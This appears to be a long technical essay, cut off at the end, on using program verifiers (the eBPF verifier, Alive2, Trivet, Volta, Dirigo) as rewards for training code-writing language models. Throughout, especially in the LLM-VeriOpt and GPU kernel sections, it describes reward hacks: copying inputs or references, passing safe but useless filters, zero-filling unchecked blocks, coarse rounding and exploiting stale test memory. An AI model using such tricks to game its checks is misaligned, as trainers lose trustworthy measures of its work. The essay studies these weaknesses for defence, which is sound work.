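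Passing the type checker still guarantees something about a program's behaviour, such as that it never adds a number to a word. No algorithm can decide exactly which programs have this property, even among programs without loops. Suppose that *Root* tried to add 1 to the word "hi" whenever D(x, y) = 0. The new program would avoid this error on all inputs exactly when D has no solution. A type checker rejects it for every D, including those for which the faulty line can never run. Language designers accept such rejections in return for a quick answer that holds for all inputs.

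The guarantee is also too weak for most tasks, since *Double* passes as easily as *Multiply*.

### Types that state correctness

In some languages a type can refer to values as well as to kinds of data. Programmers call these dependent types. Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, has them, and a Lean programmer can write the squaring specification as a type:

```
(n : Nat) → { m : Nat // m = n * n }
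```

A function of this type takes a natural number n and returns a number m together with a proof that m = n × n. *Multiply* needs almost no proof, since it returns n × n by definition. *Add-up* needs a proof by induction on the running total. *Double* cannot have this type, because it would need a proof that n + n = n × n for every n.

Checking a program against such a type means checking that it is correct. Lean can do this because the author, a person or a language model, supplies the proof, and Lean only has to confirm that each step follows its rules. Lean also requires functions used in proofs to halt, because a function that never returned could otherwise be accepted as a proof of any statement.

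Some correct programs still have no proof that Lean would accept. Suppose that whenever a version of *Root* always returns 0, Lean has a proof that it does. Then an algorithm could decide Hilbert's tenth problem by alternating between searching for a solution to D and searching for a Lean proof that none exists, until one search succeeded. So, assuming that Lean proves only true statements, some version of *Root* always returns 0 but has no Lean proof that it does. Adding axioms to Lean can make more cases provable, but the same argument applies to the extended system.

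### The eBPF verifier

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contains a widely used verifier that guarantees a limited kind of safety. A mechanism called eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel to filter network traffic, monitor other software or enforce security rules. A faulty program could crash the machine, so the verifier examines each one, and the kernel loads only those that pass.

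The eBPF verifier simulates the program and records, for each variable, a range of possible values and whether it holds a number or a memory address, so one simulated path can cover many inputs. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, a program may read the first 14 bytes of a network packet because it has already checked that the packet is at least that long. The verifier rejects reads outside the permitted memory and reads of working memory that the program has not yet written to.

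According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier explores at most a million instructions and rejects the program if it hasn't finished by then. Programs get 512 bytes of working memory and may call only approved kernel functions. The million-instruction limit applies to the verifier's own simulation, not to a run on a chosen input as a test suite's time limit does. If the simulation finishes within the limit, the verdict applies to every input.

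eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* explains that the kernel allowed no loops before version 5.3, so programmers had the compiler copy out the loop's body once for each repetition. Later versions accept a loop if the verifier can establish that it ends, but the verifier simulates it one repetition at a time, so a loop over a packet of up to 65,535 bytes can easily exceed the verifier's limit. eBPF Docs suggests scanning only the first 100 bytes if that is enough. Since version 5.17, programs can also call a kernel function that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times. Like a loop in LOOP, the call is certain to stop, so the verifier doesn't have to simulate every repetition.

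*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) presents a prototype that can analyze a simple counting loop of 1,000 iterations in two passes. Of 382 complex programs, 89 needed less than half as many simulated instructions as before. But across the full set of 6,705 programs, the prototype rejected 38 that the existing verifier accepts. Five hit the million-instruction limit, and the other 33 failed after very few simulated instructions. Kernel developers promise that new versions will accept every program that earlier ones did, so they would have to fix these failures before release.

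### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that fails verification. The program writes two records into 800 bytes of memory. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and the second starts at position u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so it never extends past byte 800. The verifier tracks that the second record's starting position and length are each between 0 and 800, but not that their sum is at most 800. It therefore calculates that the record might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

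Sometimes the compiler causes the verifier to reject a correct program. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes a two-line program that adds 1 to a queue number and returns the last bit of the result. The source code was correct, but the verifier reported an invalid memory access when the program was compiled without optimisation. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) reports five safe programs that the verifier rejected because of unsafe branches that could never run. The paper's improved verifier detected these dead branches and accepted all five programs.

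Programmers often have to rewrite safe code to get the verifier to accept it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines 72 such changes in three large eBPF projects. In 27, programmers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits, and in 22 they adjusted the source so that the compiler would produce code that passes. In a separate case, the developers of BMC, which speeds up a data cache, had to divide two programs into seven. These examples show the extra work that rejections cause but not how often rejections occur, because Jia and colleagues searched specifically for changes related to the verifier.

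Jia and colleagues' own system, Rex, doesn't use the verifier. Programmers write in a restricted form of Rust, whose compiler checks memory safety. A timer stops any program that runs too long, so nobody has to prove in advance that a program halts. However, the kernel's safety depends on the Rust compiler.

### Unsafe programs that the verifier accepts

The verifier is meant to be sound for safety, but its code has contained many bugs. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of memory safety in eBPF by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, reports 46 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in the verifier from 2024 alone. By then the verifier had grown to more than 22,000 lines of code, 11 times its original size. Huang and colleagues call it the most vulnerable part of eBPF by this count. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) added fixes in the kernel's history and reports from an automated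 tester to the catalogued vulnerabilities. They found the largest share of vulnerabilities in the code that runs programs after the verifier has accepted them, so an accepted program can do damage even when the verifier has made no mistake.

Programmers can reduce wrongful rejections by supplying proofs, but the kernel then needs a reliable proof checker. In BCF, a research extension, a solver outside the kernel looks for a proof when the verifier cannot show that a step is safe. For the program with two records, Cai and colleagues give a 33-step proof that the second record ends by byte 800. They also found 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker, which accepted some proof steps without checking them, and showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs into the kernel.

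Keel, a replacement for BCF's checker, comes with a Lean proof that it accepts a certificate only if the unsafe case is impossible. In a collection of 1,891 certificates, Keel accepted every one that BCF's checker accepted, and 16 valid ones that it had rejected. The proof doesn't cover the verifier, which still has to produce the right condition for Keel to check.

### Safe programs that do the wrong thing

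Even a perfect safety verifier would accept programs that fail at their task. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) found nine bugs in widely used eBPF programs that the verifier accepts. One was in Katran, which distributes network traffic across Meta's servers. A programmer had written "=", which assigns a value, instead of "==", which compares two. The condition was therefore true whenever the assigned value was not zero, and the program also overwrote part of its own statistics. Another was in BMC, whose code for outgoing traffic returned 2, which means "pass" for incoming packets but "drop" for outgoing ones.

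A stricter type checker can catch both mistakes. In Rust an assignment has no truth value, so the Katran line fails to type-check. Dasu and colleagues' tool also gives the codes for incoming and outgoing traffic different types, so a program cannot use one in place of the other. But types catch a mistake only if it produces a type mismatch, so a Rust program written to drop the wrong packets can still pass.

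A policy rewarded only for writing packet filters that pass the verifier could earn the full reward with a one-line filter that lets every packet through. That filter is safe to run, so fixing every bug in the verifier would not remove the exploit.

The trainer would also have to check the program against a specification, and eBPF's restrictions make this easier. Dasu and colleagues had a language model translate 115 eBPF programs from C to Rust, then used an automatic solver to look for inputs on which the two versions behave differently. They proved 109 translations equivalent, leaving aside runs that trigger certain safety faults in the original. They partly proved three more, and the last three were too complex for the tool to finish. *Root* is not an obstacle here, because eBPF programs use fixed-size numbers and run for a bounded number of steps.

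## Finite inputs: training a compiler optimizer against Alive2

If x and y are 32-bit integers, *Root* has only 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, so an algorithm can run it on all of them and check whether it always returns 0. Limiting memory makes halting decidable too. A program with b bits of memory, including those that store its position in the code, can be in at most 2ᵇ states. If it runs for more than 2ᵇ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. An exact checker therefore exists for programs with finitely many inputs and limited memory whenever an algorithm can determine which outputs are right.

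Fixed-size numbers also change what a program computes. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only the last 32 bits of each result, so *Multiply* returns 0 for n = 65,536, whose square is 2³². With the polynomial x² − 61(y + 1)² − 1, *Root* now returns 1 at x = 1 and y = 65,535, because 61 × 65,536² is a multiple of 2³². The specification has to define whether such answers count as correct.

Trying all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit inputs would also take about 585 years at a billion pairs a second, and a third 32-bit input would multiply that time by about four billion.

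### Searching without trying every input

Practical tools look for a counterexample by reasoning about many inputs at once. To compare two loop-free functions, a tool builds a logical formula with a true-or-false variable for each bit of the input. The formula is true exactly when the functions' results differ. A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe an input on which the functions differ, and if it proves that there are none, the functions are equivalent.

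Suppose the claim is that n + n is always even for a 32-bit n. A counterexample would need the last bit of n + n to be 1. That bit depends only on the last bit of n, and it is 0 whether n ends in 0 or 1. The solver can therefore rule out all four billion inputs by checking two cases, without considering the other 31 bits. In harder problems, the solver guesses some bits and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies which guesses caused it and never tries that combination again.

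SMT solvers extend this method to numbers, arrays and other data. For fixed-size integers, most translate the arithmetic into operations on single bits and use SAT methods. *Towards Bit-Width-Independent Proofs in SMT Solvers* (Niemetz, Preiner and colleagues, 2019) describes such solvers as highly efficient in practice, although they do worse on multiplication of very wide integers.

No known method for checking equivalence is fast in every case. A loop-free program with fixed-size inputs corresponds to a circuit of logic gates, and deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems for which a "no" answer is easy to confirm given the right evidence, in this case an input on which the circuits differ.

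Rice's theorem would be false for circuits if "undecidable" were simply replaced with "slow to decide". The property "outputs 1 when every input bit is 0" is semantic and non-trivial, but running the circuit once decides it. Borchert and Stephan (1996), in *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory*, therefore considered properties that depend only on how many inputs make a circuit output 1, such as "none", "exactly 17" or "an odd number". Equivalence has this form because a third circuit can compare two circuits and output 1 whenever they differ. The two are equivalent if no input makes the third circuit output 1.

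Borchert and Stephan proved that every non-trivial property of this kind is UP-hard. UP is the class of problems where each "yes" has exactly one hint that confirms it, and a fast test for any of these properties would solve every problem in UP quickly. One of those problems is a form of factoring, so the test would also break RSA encryption. Cryptographers have conjectured a closer analogue of Rice's theorem, in which any semantic property that a fast algorithm can decide by reading a circuit can also be decided quickly by running the circuit on chosen inputs.

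### Finite, but of any size

Decidability depends on fixing the size in advance. For example, an algorithm can check whether the sentence "everyone admires someone, and nobody admires themselves" is true in some group of ten people by listing every possible pattern of admiration. But no algorithm can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is true in some finite group when the group can be any size. This is Trakhtenbrot's theorem, on which Gumbau Mezquita based his objection to Melo and colleagues.

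The usual proof translates a program M into a sentence that describes a complete record of a halting run. The record must begin with M's starting state, each entry must follow from the one before, and the last must show that M has stopped. A finite structure that fits this description exists exactly when M halts. *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (Kirst and Larchey-Wendling, 2021) gives a computer-checked proof and shows that the problem is undecidable even with just one relation between pairs, such as "admires". With only properties of single things, such as "is tall", it is decidable. Searching larger and larger structures will eventually find one that fits if any exists, but it can never establish that none does.

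Compiler developers face a similar problem because they want their rules to hold for integers of every width. Suppose *Root* uses unsigned w-bit integers and returns 0 whenever a calculation overflows. For each w, an algorithm can decide whether *Root* always returns 0. With the polynomial above, *Root* always returns 0 at widths up to 61 bits, but from 62 bits on the first true solution fits and *Root* returns 1 for it. For an arbitrary polynomial D, *Root* always returns 0 at every width exactly when D has no solution in natural numbers, and no algorithm can decide whether that is true for every D.

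Niemetz and colleagues translate claims about all bit widths into statements about whole numbers of unlimited size. The logic of those statements is undecidable, but solvers still prove many of them. Earlier researchers had checked one of the study's rule sets only at widths from 1 to 65.

### How Alive2 compares two functions

LLVM is an open-source compiler system used for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. It translates source code into an intermediate language, then rewrites each function many times to make it faster. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that compares a function before and after a rewrite. The original function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one.

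Alive2 doesn't require the two functions to be equivalent. LLVM leaves the effect of some operations undefined, such as division by zero, so that the compiler can assume they never happen. Other faulty operations produce a marker called poison, which spreads to any result calculated from it. The new function must *refine* the original:

- Where the original returns an ordinary value, the new function must return the same value.
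- Where the original returns poison, the new function may return anything, but it must not do anything undefined.
- Where the original does something undefined, the new function may do anything.

For example, LLVM used to replace "if x then y, otherwise false" with "x and y". If x is false and y is poison, the original returns false but the replacement returns poison, so the replacement is wrong. Most of the faults that Alive2 found while LLVM compiled five real applications were of this kind.

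Alive2 represents each variable by a formula for its bits and another for whether it is poison. It uses Z3, an SMT solver, to search for an input on which refinement fails, and accepts the rewrite if Z3 proves that none exists. Alive2 splits this check into several smaller ones, such as whether the new function has undefined behavior only where the original does, and whether ordinary return values agree.

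Alive2 copies out a loop's body a set number of times and ignores any run that needs more iterations. It can therefore accept a rewrite that goes wrong only in a later iteration. Some optimizations merge 32 iterations into one, and Alive2 must then copy the original body at least 64 times to cover two iterations of the new loop.

The solver can also run out of time. Lopes and colleagues limited Z3 to one minute and one gigabyte of memory per query. When LLVM compiled the database SQLite, about 12,200 comparisons involved a function that had changed. Alive2 verified 2,314 of these rewrites and found faults in 38. It ran out of time or memory on 2,202, and 7,543 used features it did not support. Across the five applications, raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of verified rewrites by less than 5%.

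Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 known LLVM bugs, and it missed seven. One appeared only after about 65,000 loop iterations, one involved an infinite loop, and five depended on function calls changing memory in a way that Alive2 assumed they could not. Lopes and colleagues also found six bugs that made Z3 give wrong answers.

Lopes and colleagues wanted Alive2 to raise no false alarms, even if it missed some bugs, because false alarms would make compiler developers stop trusting its reports. A trainer would usually prefer false alarms to missed bugs, because missing a bug means rewarding an incorrect program.

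### A reward built on Alive2

*LLM-VeriOpt*, presented by Fang, Kang and colleagues in February 2026, used Alive2 to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The model reads an unoptimized function in LLVM's intermediate language and writes a faster one. The reference answers came from LLVM's own instcombine pass, which applies thousands of small simplifications.

The functions came from C and C++ programs in the test suites of the LLVM and GCC compilers. Fang and colleagues kept a function for training only if Alive2 could verify the reference answer. They dropped cases that timed out, contained undefined behaviour or exceeded 2,048 tokens, and some in which Alive2 showed that instcombine had made a mistake. This left 34,190 training functions, and they built a separate test set of 4,386 in the same way. This selection removed most of the difficulties that Alive2 had with SQLite.

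The main reward for an answer is

r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b.

Here t is 1 if the answer has the requested format, a is 1 if Alive2 verifies it, and m is 1 if it matches the reference exactly. Each is 0 otherwise. b is a BLEU score between 0 and 1, which measures how many short sequences of symbols the answer shares with the reference.

| Answer | t | a | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 | – | – | b (0 to 1) |
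| Right format, not verified | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + b (1 to 2) |
| Verified, but different from the reference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 + b (2 to 3) |
| Verified and identical to the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An unverified answer can never outscore a verified one, however similar it is to the reference. When all the model's attempts at a function fail, similarity still gives it something to learn from, because the attempt closest to the reference scores highest.

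The ordering applies to single answers, not to a policy's average reward. Suppose one policy always writes verified code that looks little like the reference, with b = 0.1, and earns 2.1. Another copies the reference exactly in 60% of its attempts and otherwise writes wrong code with b = 0.5. Its average reward is higher, at 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3.0, although only 60% of its programs are correct. The reward is therefore hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, even if every Alive2 verdict is right.

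A model can also score well by returning the input unchanged. An unchanged function is always correct, so it earns 2 + b, more than any failed attempt to improve it. If b is 0.5 for both the copy and a failed attempt, a policy that tries to reproduce the reference must succeed more than 40% of the time to outscore one that copies the input. Before training, the model copied its input in 56.8% of the tests.

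### From correct code to faster code

Training directly on this reward produced a weak model, and Alive2 verified 50.1% of its answers. Fang and colleagues used the model's mistakes and Alive2's error messages to teach a fresh copy to write a draft, predict Alive2's result and correct the draft. Further reinforcement learning rewarded both the final code and the prediction. The model used its predictions to repair its drafts, but a policy that can predict its checker's results could also use this skill to find wrong programs that pass.

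The last stage dropped the similarity terms and rewarded speed. An answer earned nothing unless Alive2 verified it and it was faster than the original. Otherwise the reward was

(min(1, (u − 1)/(U − 1)))^γ,

where u is the speedup and U is a cap, set so that 80% of instcombine's speedups on the training functions fell at or below it. Copying the input now earns 0. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which favours large speedups but also makes risky rewrites more attractive. If γ is 2, a safe rewrite that gets halfway to the cap earns 0.25, while one that reaches the cap but is correct only half the time earns 0.5 on average.

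In practice, the share of verified answers did not fall during this stage.

| Share of the 4,386 test functions | Before training | After the correctness stage | After the speed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by Alive2 | 73.2% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| Verified, excluding copies of the input | 16.4% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Inconclusive | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The remaining answers were invalid code or changed what the function did. Fang and colleagues gave inconclusive answers no credit for correctness in training and did not count them as correct in the results. If all of Alive2's definite verdicts are right, between 89.9% and 91.4% of the final model's answers are correct.

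When Alive2 does not verify an answer, the system keeps the original function, so a timeout can lose a speedup but cannot introduce an error. With this fallback, the final model's code was 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code on average, compared with 2.39 times for instcombine. The model did better than instcombine on 20.1% of the functions and worse on 22.6%. In one case, instcombine left eight instructions that stored zeros in memory and read them back, and the model replaced them all with "return 0".

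Fang and colleagues estimated these speedups by adding up LLVM's predicted delay for each instruction; they did not time the programs. The sum counts an instruction in a loop once, however often it runs, so a rewrite that shortened the code but made the loop repeat more often could still seem faster. They acknowledge that the estimate would fail for larger changes to loops, but consider it adequate for the small simplifications they study.

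The reliability of the reward's correctness part depends on the function. For loop-free code that Alive2 fully supports, the verdict is exact whenever the solver finishes, apart from bugs in the tools and a simplified treatment of undefined values. If the solver times out, the only possible error is rejecting a correct program. For code with loops, Alive2 can also accept an incorrect program, and the fallback offers no protection because the system treats the answer as verified. Fang and colleagues found a couple of wrong verdicts in their test set and think loops were the likely cause. Such cases were rare because instcombine makes no complex changes to loops and the reward did not encourage such changes.

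### Proofs for longer loops and every width

In September, *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Trivet, which replaces the solver's search with a written proof. Ordinary software first sets up the statement to prove in Lean and handles the routine cases of undefined behaviour. A language model, GPT-5.5, then fills in the remaining steps, and Lean checks the result. At the same time, the model searches for a counterexample, which Lean also checks.

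Trivet proved all 74 valid rewrites and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Alive2 verified 20 of the 30 valid rewrites that were loop-free and had fixed widths, but ran out of time on the other ten, even with two hours for each. One of those ten replaces the test "(x / y) × y ≤ x" with "true", where the division rounds down. The inequality follows directly from the definition of rounding down, but a solver that works on single bits has to reason about entire division and multiplication circuits. Trivet proved the 32-bit version in 339 seconds.

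A Lean proof can also leave the width unspecified, and Trivet proved 30 loop-free rewrites correct for every width they allow. It handles loops by induction. One such rewrite removes a loop much like the one in Hoare's division program. The original code sets x to n / a, rounded down, then repeatedly subtracts b from x and counts the subtractions. The new code divides n by a × b. The proof shows that the number of subtractions already made plus the number still to come always equals n / (a × b), rounded down. Each pass adds one to the first number and takes one from the second, so a single argument covers any number of passes.

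Trivet's one failure was a rewrite close to replacing *Add-up* with *Multiply*. The original adds x to a total n times, and the new code returns x × n. If n is 0 and x is poison, the original never uses x and returns 0, but the new code returns poison. The model proposed five counterexamples for the 32-bit version, but Lean accepted none of them.

Trivet is still incomplete and currently covers only integer instructions and a narrow class of loops. It is also slow, averaging 487 seconds on the 15 easier fixed-width rewrites that Alive2 verified in less than a second each. In a cost comparison, its successful loop-free proofs averaged $1.47. At that price, checking one correct answer for each of Fang and colleagues' training functions would cost about $50,000, and reinforcement learning needs several answers per function. A trainer could reduce the cost by sending Trivet only the rewrites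 that involve loops or that Alive2 leaves undecided.

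## GPU kernels: an exact equivalence checker for a restricted class

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and does part of a neural network's arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices. Faster kernels can save AI companies a lot of money, and several groups have trained language models to write them. The tasks often come from KernelBench, a collection of reference programs in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The model reads a reference program and has to write kernels that compute the same results in less time.

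Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave each correct submission the score

S = 0.3 + (running time of the reference) / (running time of the submission)

and gave incorrect ones 0. They counted a submission as correct if it agreed with the reference on randomly chosen inputs, so a wrong kernel could still earn a reward. For many kernels, an exact check is possible. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a tool that decides whether two kernels are equivalent. No algorithm can do this for arbitrary programs, so Volta handles only a restricted class.

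### What Volta must know in advance

A GPU runs a kernel's code in thousands of threads at once. The threads belong to blocks, typically of 128 to 1,024 threads, and each block usually computes one tile of the output. Threads in the same block exchange intermediate results through shared memory and coordinate with barriers, where each thread waits until the others have arrived.

Volta handles a kernel only if it can work out the following without knowing the input values:

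- the number of blocks, and of threads in each block
- the size of each tensor, an array of numbers that the kernel reads or writes
- the memory address that each thread uses at each step
- the direction that each thread takes at each branch

A branch may depend on the thread's ID or on a loop counter, but not on the input values. *Root* breaks this rule because it branches on whether D(x, y) is 0. If a kernel breaks a rule, Volta stops with an error.

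When a kernel meets these conditions, Volta can follow each thread's loops and branches and treat the thread as a plain list of instructions, provided the list is finite. A kernel that never branches on its input could still run an endless search on fixed numbers, as *Wait* does. Volta would follow that search forever, so a trainer still needs a time limit.

Fast kernels usually meet the conditions anyway, because programmers tune them for particular tensor sizes and plan memory use in advance. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) reports that in all KernelBench tasks up to level 3, the input values don't affect the order of operations or the sizes of the results. Such regularity is less common among GPU programs in general. Driscoll and colleagues cite a survey of 2,770 programs in which 59.5% had memory accesses of this predictable kind.

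### Why one schedule is enough

Between barriers, a GPU may run a block's threads in any order, and there are far too many orders to try. The order can affect the result, because if one thread reads a memory cell that another writes, it may get the old value or the new one. Programmers call this a data race.

Volta replaces the input numbers with symbols and runs the threads one at a time, each until it reaches a barrier. It records which threads have read or written each memory cell. If two threads access the same cell with no barrier between the accesses, and at least one access is a write, Volta reports a race. If every thread is waiting and no barrier can open, it reports a deadlock. Otherwise it produces a formula for each output number.

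Driscoll and colleagues proved that this one schedule is enough. Two instructions from different threads can swap places without changing the result, unless they use the same cell and one of them writes to it. If there is no race, such swaps can turn any schedule into any other, so all schedules produce the same formulas. The formal property is confluence, which means that any two partial runs from the same starting point can continue to the same state. They checked the proof in Agda, a proof checker, and also proved that every race Volta reports can occur in a real run.

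Races are hard to find by testing because a faulty kernel may still give correct results on the GPU used for the test. Volta rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial on adding up numbers. Those three relied on groups of 32 threads running in lockstep, which NVIDIA later stopped guaranteeing.

### Comparing the formulas

If the formulas contain only addition and multiplication, Volta can compare their coefficients, as with Beck's polynomial programs. Many neural network kernels also use exponentials, so the difference between two formulas can take the form

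p₁(x)·e^(h₁(x)) + p₂(x)·e^(h₂(x)) + … + pₘ(x)·e^(hₘ(x)),

where each p and h is a polynomial. We can assume that no two exponents are the same, since terms with equal exponents can be added together. We can also assume that no exponent has a constant term, since e^(x + 1) is just e times e^x. Driscoll and colleagues proved that under these assumptions the sum is zero for every x only if every coefficient polynomial p is zero.

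With one variable, as x grows, one exponent, say hₘ, eventually exceeds all the others by an ever-growing amount. Dividing the whole sum by e^(hₘ(x)) leaves pₘ(x) plus terms that shrink towards zero, because a shrinking exponential outweighs any polynomial. The total is always zero, so pₘ(x) must shrink towards zero too, which a polynomial can do only if it is zero everywhere. The same argument then removes the other terms one by one. With several variables, replacing each one by a random multiple of a single variable almost always keeps different exponents different, so the one-variable proof still applies.

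Volta can therefore multiply out, collect the terms with equal exponents, and check whether they all cancel. If any term remains, the kernels differ on some input. For kernels in the class whose formulas have this form, Volta's method is sound and complete.

### Softmax with four inputs

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Language models use it in attention, the step that determines how much each word draws on the others. For four inputs x₀ to x₃, the first output is

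y₀ = e^(x₀) / D, where D = e^(x₀) + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + e^(x₃).

In a simple kernel with four threads, each thread stores one exponential in shared memory, waits at a barrier, adds up all four and divides its own by the sum. Without the barrier, thread 0 might read thread 1's cell before thread 1 had written to it, and Volta would report a race.

FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for attention, computes softmax differently. It goes through the inputs once, keeping a running total and the largest input so far. Let M₁ be the larger of x₀ and x₁, M₂ the larger of M₁ and x₂, and M₃ the larger of M₂ and x₃. Volta's formula for the first output is then

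y₀ = e^(x₀ − M₃) / E, where

E = ((e^(x₀ − M₁) + e^(x₁ − M₁))·e^(M₁ − M₂) + e^(x₂ − M₂))·e^(M₂ − M₃) + e^(x₃ − M₃).

Multiplying out adds the exponents. The first term's exponent becomes (x₀ − M₁) + (M₁ − M₂) + (M₂ − M₃), which is x₀ − M₃. The other terms simplify in the same way, so

E = e^(x₀ − M₃) + e^(x₁ − M₃) + e^(x₂ − M₃) + e^(x₃ − M₃).

The two fractions are equal if e^(x₀)·E and e^(x₀ − M₃)·D are equal. Both products expand to the same four terms, with exponents x₀ + x₀ − M₃, x₀ + x₁ − M₃, x₀ + x₂ − M₃ and x₀ + x₃ − M₃, so they are equal. The same argument applies to the other three outputs, so the kernels are equivalent.

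The maxima cancel here regardless of their values. The completeness proof does not cover maxima in general, or exponentials inside other exponentials, so Volta may fail to detect that some formulas containing them are equal.

General-purpose solvers do worse on such formulas. Z3, the solver Alive2 uses, stopped without an answer after three seconds on a single output number of each FlashAttention kernel. When Driscoll and colleagues added the rule that e^x·e^y = e^(x + y), it ran for more than five minutes and still stopped without an answer.

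### Speed and coverage

Volta took less than three minutes on every benchmark. The table gives the total time to compare one block of an optimized kernel with one block of a simple reference.

| Optimized kernels | Origin | Time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 128 numbers | NVIDIA tutorial | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication, 64 × 64 tile | Online tutorial | 121–129 seconds |
| Attention | FlashAttention methods | 158–163 seconds |
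| Convolution | Language model | 46 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication, 32 × 32 tile | Claude Code | 42–53 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication, three tile sizes | TileLang compiler | 4–79 seconds |

The convolution kernel came from a Stanford project in which language models improved their code over 13 rounds, and it ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version.

Kernels that sort numbers or select the largest few fall outside the class, because their branches depend on the data. Some large language models use such kernels to choose which parts of the network process each word. Volta also cannot compare kernels that divide the work among blocks differently, and it does not support square roots, trigonometric functions or some newer methods of asynchronous data transfer. A trainer who rewarded only the kernels that Volta verifies would give no reward to correct kernels of these kinds.

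A policy could also exploit a shortcut in the current version of Volta, which compares only block 0 of each kernel, on the assumption that the other blocks behave alike. That is reasonable for code written by a person or a compiler, but a policy could write a kernel that branches on its block number, computing block 0 correctly and filling the rest of the output with zeros. Checking every block would prevent this. The tutorial's matrix multiplication has 4,096 blocks, and checking them at two minutes each would take nearly six days on one processor core, though many cores could share the work. Ordinary random tests would catch the zeros at once, so a trainer could use them alongside Volta.

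### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Volta treats every number as a real number with unlimited precision, but a GPU rounds its results. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. In a different order, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Most optimized kernels change the order of additions to share them among threads, so a checker that required identical rounding would reject many useful kernels. Driscoll and colleagues ignore rounding, as kernel developers usually do when they rearrange arithmetic.

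As a result, Volta can declare two kernels equivalent when one of them fails in practice. If one input is 100, the simple softmax kernel computes e^100, which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the value overflows to infinity, and the kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value. The FlashAttention version subtracts the largest input first, so it returns a sensible answer. If the reference were the FlashAttention version, a policy could submit the simple one and Volta would accept it.

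Volta also treats a number as unchanged when it is converted from 32 bits to 16. A policy could therefore make its kernel faster by rounding intermediate results coarsely, without failing the check. Running both kernels and comparing their outputs within a tolerance can expose either problem, but only on inputs that make the outputs differ by more than the tolerance.

### Wrong kernels that passed random tests

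The tolerance that allows for harmless rounding can also hide real errors. Biberstein and colleagues examined 6,988 programs that an AI agent had written for KernelBench and that had passed random tests. Their tool, Dirigo, found bugs in 600 of them. For 226, it found an input that produced a clearly wrong result. The other 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example through data races or reads outside the permitted memory. Many of the programs were near-copies, and the bugs affected 68 of the 100 tasks.

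In one buggy kernel, a loop stopped one step early, so the kernel summed only half of the values. The next operation was GELU, a function that returns almost 0 for any strongly negative number. With KernelBench's usual random inputs, the full sum and the half sum were both strongly negative, so GELU returned almost 0 for both. In 400,000 sampled outputs, the right and wrong answers never differed by more than 0.0005, while the tests allowed a difference of 0.01. Other inputs make the error much larger.

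Dirigo picks one output at a time and uses a solver to check it for all inputs, whereas random testing checks every output for a few inputs. Like Volta, Dirigo treats values as real numbers. For 218 of the 226 wrong results, checking the first output it picked revealed the error.

Volta's method would also expose the faulty loop, because the formula for half the sum differs from the formula for the whole. Volta could not be used on most of these programs, which mix kernels with PyTorch operations and often merge several operations into one kernel. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that Volta could check only about 242 of the 6,988 even if it could compare a kernel with a single PyTorch operation. Dirigo covers more but is still incomplete. It proved 1,646 programs correct for every output, could not handle 1,872, and ran out of time on 1,175.

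Baronio and colleagues found another way for wrong kernels to pass KernelBench's tests. The test software ran the reference first and then reused the memory holding its output for the submission's output. The right answers were still there, so a kernel could pass by computing only part of the output. The researchers fixed this by running the submission first. An equivalence checker would have rejected such a kernel because it would have found no formula for the missing part.

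### Correct programs that avoid the task

Most of the hacks reported in kernel training return the right results. In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, a small model often copied the PyTorch reference. A copy scores 0.3 for being correct plus 1 for matching the reference's speed, or 1.3 in total. A model whose own kernels are correct half the time would need the correct ones to run 2.3 times as fast as the reference to average the same score. For a model that rarely writes a working kernel, copies may be the only submissions that score, so training strongly reinforces them.

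Larger models do this too. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes six kinds of hack, most of which leave the real computation to PyTorch while appearing to use a new kernel. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar programs, as well as "lazy" ones that replace only a trivial step. The table sorts the main hacks by how an exact equivalence checker for whole programs would classify them.

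| What the submission does | Result | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|
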